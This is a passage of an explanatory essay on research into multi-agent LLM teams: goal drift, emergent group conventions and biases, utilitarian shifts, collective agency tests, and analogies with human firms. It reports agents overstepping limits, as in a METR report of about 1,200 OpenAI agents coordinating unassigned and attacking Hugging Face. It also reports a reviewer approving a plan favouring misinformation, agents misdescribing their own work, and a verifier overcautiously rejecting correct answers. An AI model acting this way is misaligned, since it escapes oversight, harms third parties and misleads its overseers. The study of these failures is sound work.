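A team can also fail when its task involves no ethical conflict. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes "goal drift", in which a temporary or local objective comes to dominate the overall task. In its example, a team answers questions by searching for information, and one agent, the verifier, checks the searchers' answers. The verifier accepts only answers that are beyond doubt, so it keeps rejecting correct ones, and the searchers keep revising until the team runs out of time or delivers a worse answer.

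The verifier in this example is still doing its assigned job, though perhaps too strictly if its role prompt tells it to reject doubtful answers. The searchers are also doing as they were told. Checking each agent against its role might reveal few departures, even though the team never answered the question.

The researchers' remedy is a separate agent that watches the work and intervenes when the team drifts. They cite Mintzberg's account of direct supervision in organizations as a precedent. In a team with five roles, an untrained supervisor made performance worse, while one trained for the job raised it by 5.34 points. Adding a supervisor is not enough by itself, because it has to recognize which apparently reasonable steps waste effort.

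### Conventions and judgements that form in groups

The agents in the teams so far had different jobs, but groups can also depart from their members' individual tendencies when every agent has the same job. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and gain points if they match (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). Each agent remembers its recent encounters, but nobody asks the group to agree on a word. An earlier study found that groups playing this game settle on a shared convention, and can favour one word even when the agents have no preference beforehand.

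Flint and colleagues simulated groups using the choices of four language models, and found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. They measured each agent's individual preference before it had interacted with others. When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", they individually favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", the four models had almost the same individual preferences, yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. Group preferences could differ from individual ones because an agent's later choices also depended on what it remembered.

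Group size mattered too. In one case, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between two words, but the share of groups that settled on the same word rose from 63% to 100% as groups grew. The largest groups were therefore highly predictable from the behaviour of other large groups, but not from the preferences of a single agent.

Moral judgements can shift in a similar way. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or groups of three. All six models tested became more willing to accept directly harming one person to benefit others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people, though for GPT-4.1 the change was clear only in groups of three. They found no significant change when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

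Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because their members give more weight to consequences. In the AI groups, the shift seemed to come from weaker attention to moral rules in some models and greater impartiality in others. Advice that helps a human committee may therefore not help a group of models.

These experiments used games and questionnaires, so they are weak evidence of what agents do at work. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately made contact with each other. It reports that many joined collective projects that nobody had assigned, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

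### When a group can count as one agent

Saying that such a group "wanted" something may explain very little. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one agent that rationally pursues a goal correctly predicts what it does, including when someone changes its circumstances.

The test compares two models of the same group. The detailed model includes each member and what that member responds to. The simple one replaces the members with a single agent that has a goal. A researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as the reward for an action, makes the corresponding change in the simple one, and checks whether both changes lead to the same behaviour.

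A common type of learning system, made up of an actor and a critic, passes this test. The actor chooses the actions that the critic rates most highly, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like one agent that pursues it, because if a different action starts to bring the most reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor follows them.

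Agents that share a goal can still fail to act as one agent. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Both get 1 point if they both choose A, 2 points if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick B for both, but two separate agents can stay stuck on A because neither gains by switching alone. To act as one agent, each would have to expect the other to adapt to its choice.

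Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with a goal. Compared with a forecast that pollution would not change, this method reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The way a group combines its members' choices can therefore determine whether it is useful to speak of the group's goal.

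The researchers have only sketched how to apply the test to language-model agents. For the news team, someone would have to propose a goal, such as maximizing views. They would then change the data so that true stories drew more views, have the team write the software again many times, and check whether the new versions favoured true stories. They would also need a baseline forecast and further changes that they had not used to choose the goal.

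The software from the example could not pass this test on its own. Its ranking formula does not include views, so it would keep recommending misinformation even if readers preferred true stories. Someone who looked only at its 4.1 million views might have concluded that it was designed to attract readers whatever the harm.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks the more modest question of whether agents form an integrated group at all or are just a collection of individuals. In his main experiments, ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 30 too high and every agent lowers its guess by 10, the group ends up 70 too low, so the agents need to respond differently from one another.

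Riedl tested whether the agents' combined guesses helped predict the group's next result in ways that individual guesses did not. With basic instructions, the agents showed little coordinated alignment. They developed stable, complementary roles when he gave each one a different personality and told it to consider what the others might do. Rewording the role prompts can therefore change how a group works, even with the same model and task.

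### How far the comparison with firms holds

Shen and colleagues compare the failures of their AI consultancy and software team with those of human organizations, where barriers to information and conflicting local incentives cause trouble even when people mean well. They did not give the same tasks to human teams, so the comparison is only an analogy.

The analogy between human organizations and systems of AI agents is strongest in three features they share. Both delegate work, so whoever divides it up decides which parts of the original purpose to pass on. Both give their members partial information, so one member can write a sincere account of a program without knowing what another has built. Both set local goals, and a verifier that rejects correct answers resembles a branch manager who pursues his own target at the bank's expense. The findings on middle managers are a good reason to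 check what each agent was told before relying on the top-level instruction, but they do not show how much of that instruction is lost in an AI system.

The members of an AI team may all be copies of one model, so findings that depend on people having different backgrounds and interests apply less well to them. At Utilco, for example, managers split into groups that understood the reorganization differently. Copies are more likely to share a misreading, as managers with similar training do, which makes them poor reviewers of one another's work. But agents in the consultancy noticed different problems depending on their roles, so copies are not fully interchangeable.

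Findings about unreliable memory, such as Golden's, apply less when there are complete logs. The finding that managers often change a strategy without their superiors knowing also applies less, provided somebody reads the logs. Reading them can be difficult. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them, and still lacked a small part of the communication. Outsiders usually cannot see the logs, and an agent's account of its own work can be wrong even when the log records it exactly.

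Developers can also build procedures into the software, so that an agent cannot skip a required step. Oota and colleagues did this for single agents' plans. The findings on decoupling between policy and practice apply less when software enforces the rules, since an organization cannot quietly ignore a rule that its software applies every time. Enforcement helps much less when a policy is followed but has no effect. The software team's rules required a colleague's approval, and the agents obtained it, but the reviews did not stop the team from recommending misinformation.

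Finally, agents have no salaries or rivals for promotion, so two explanations of managers' behaviour do not transfer easily to them. Guth and MacMillan explain why middle managers obstruct strategies by what those managers expect to gain or lose, and the executives Quinn studied stayed vague partly to avoid giving opponents a target. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models worked no harder for outcomes they preferred, which suggests that self-interest is a weaker guide to models' behaviour than to managers'.

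But an agent can act like an employee avoiding trouble even when it has nothing to fear. The reviewer that approved a colleague's plan to favour misinformation, for example, had no boss to please. Shen and colleagues think models accommodate one another's requests because they are trained to be helpful. A company might correct a deferential employee by changing how it awards bonuses, but a developer would have to change the agent's instructions or training and then retest the whole team.
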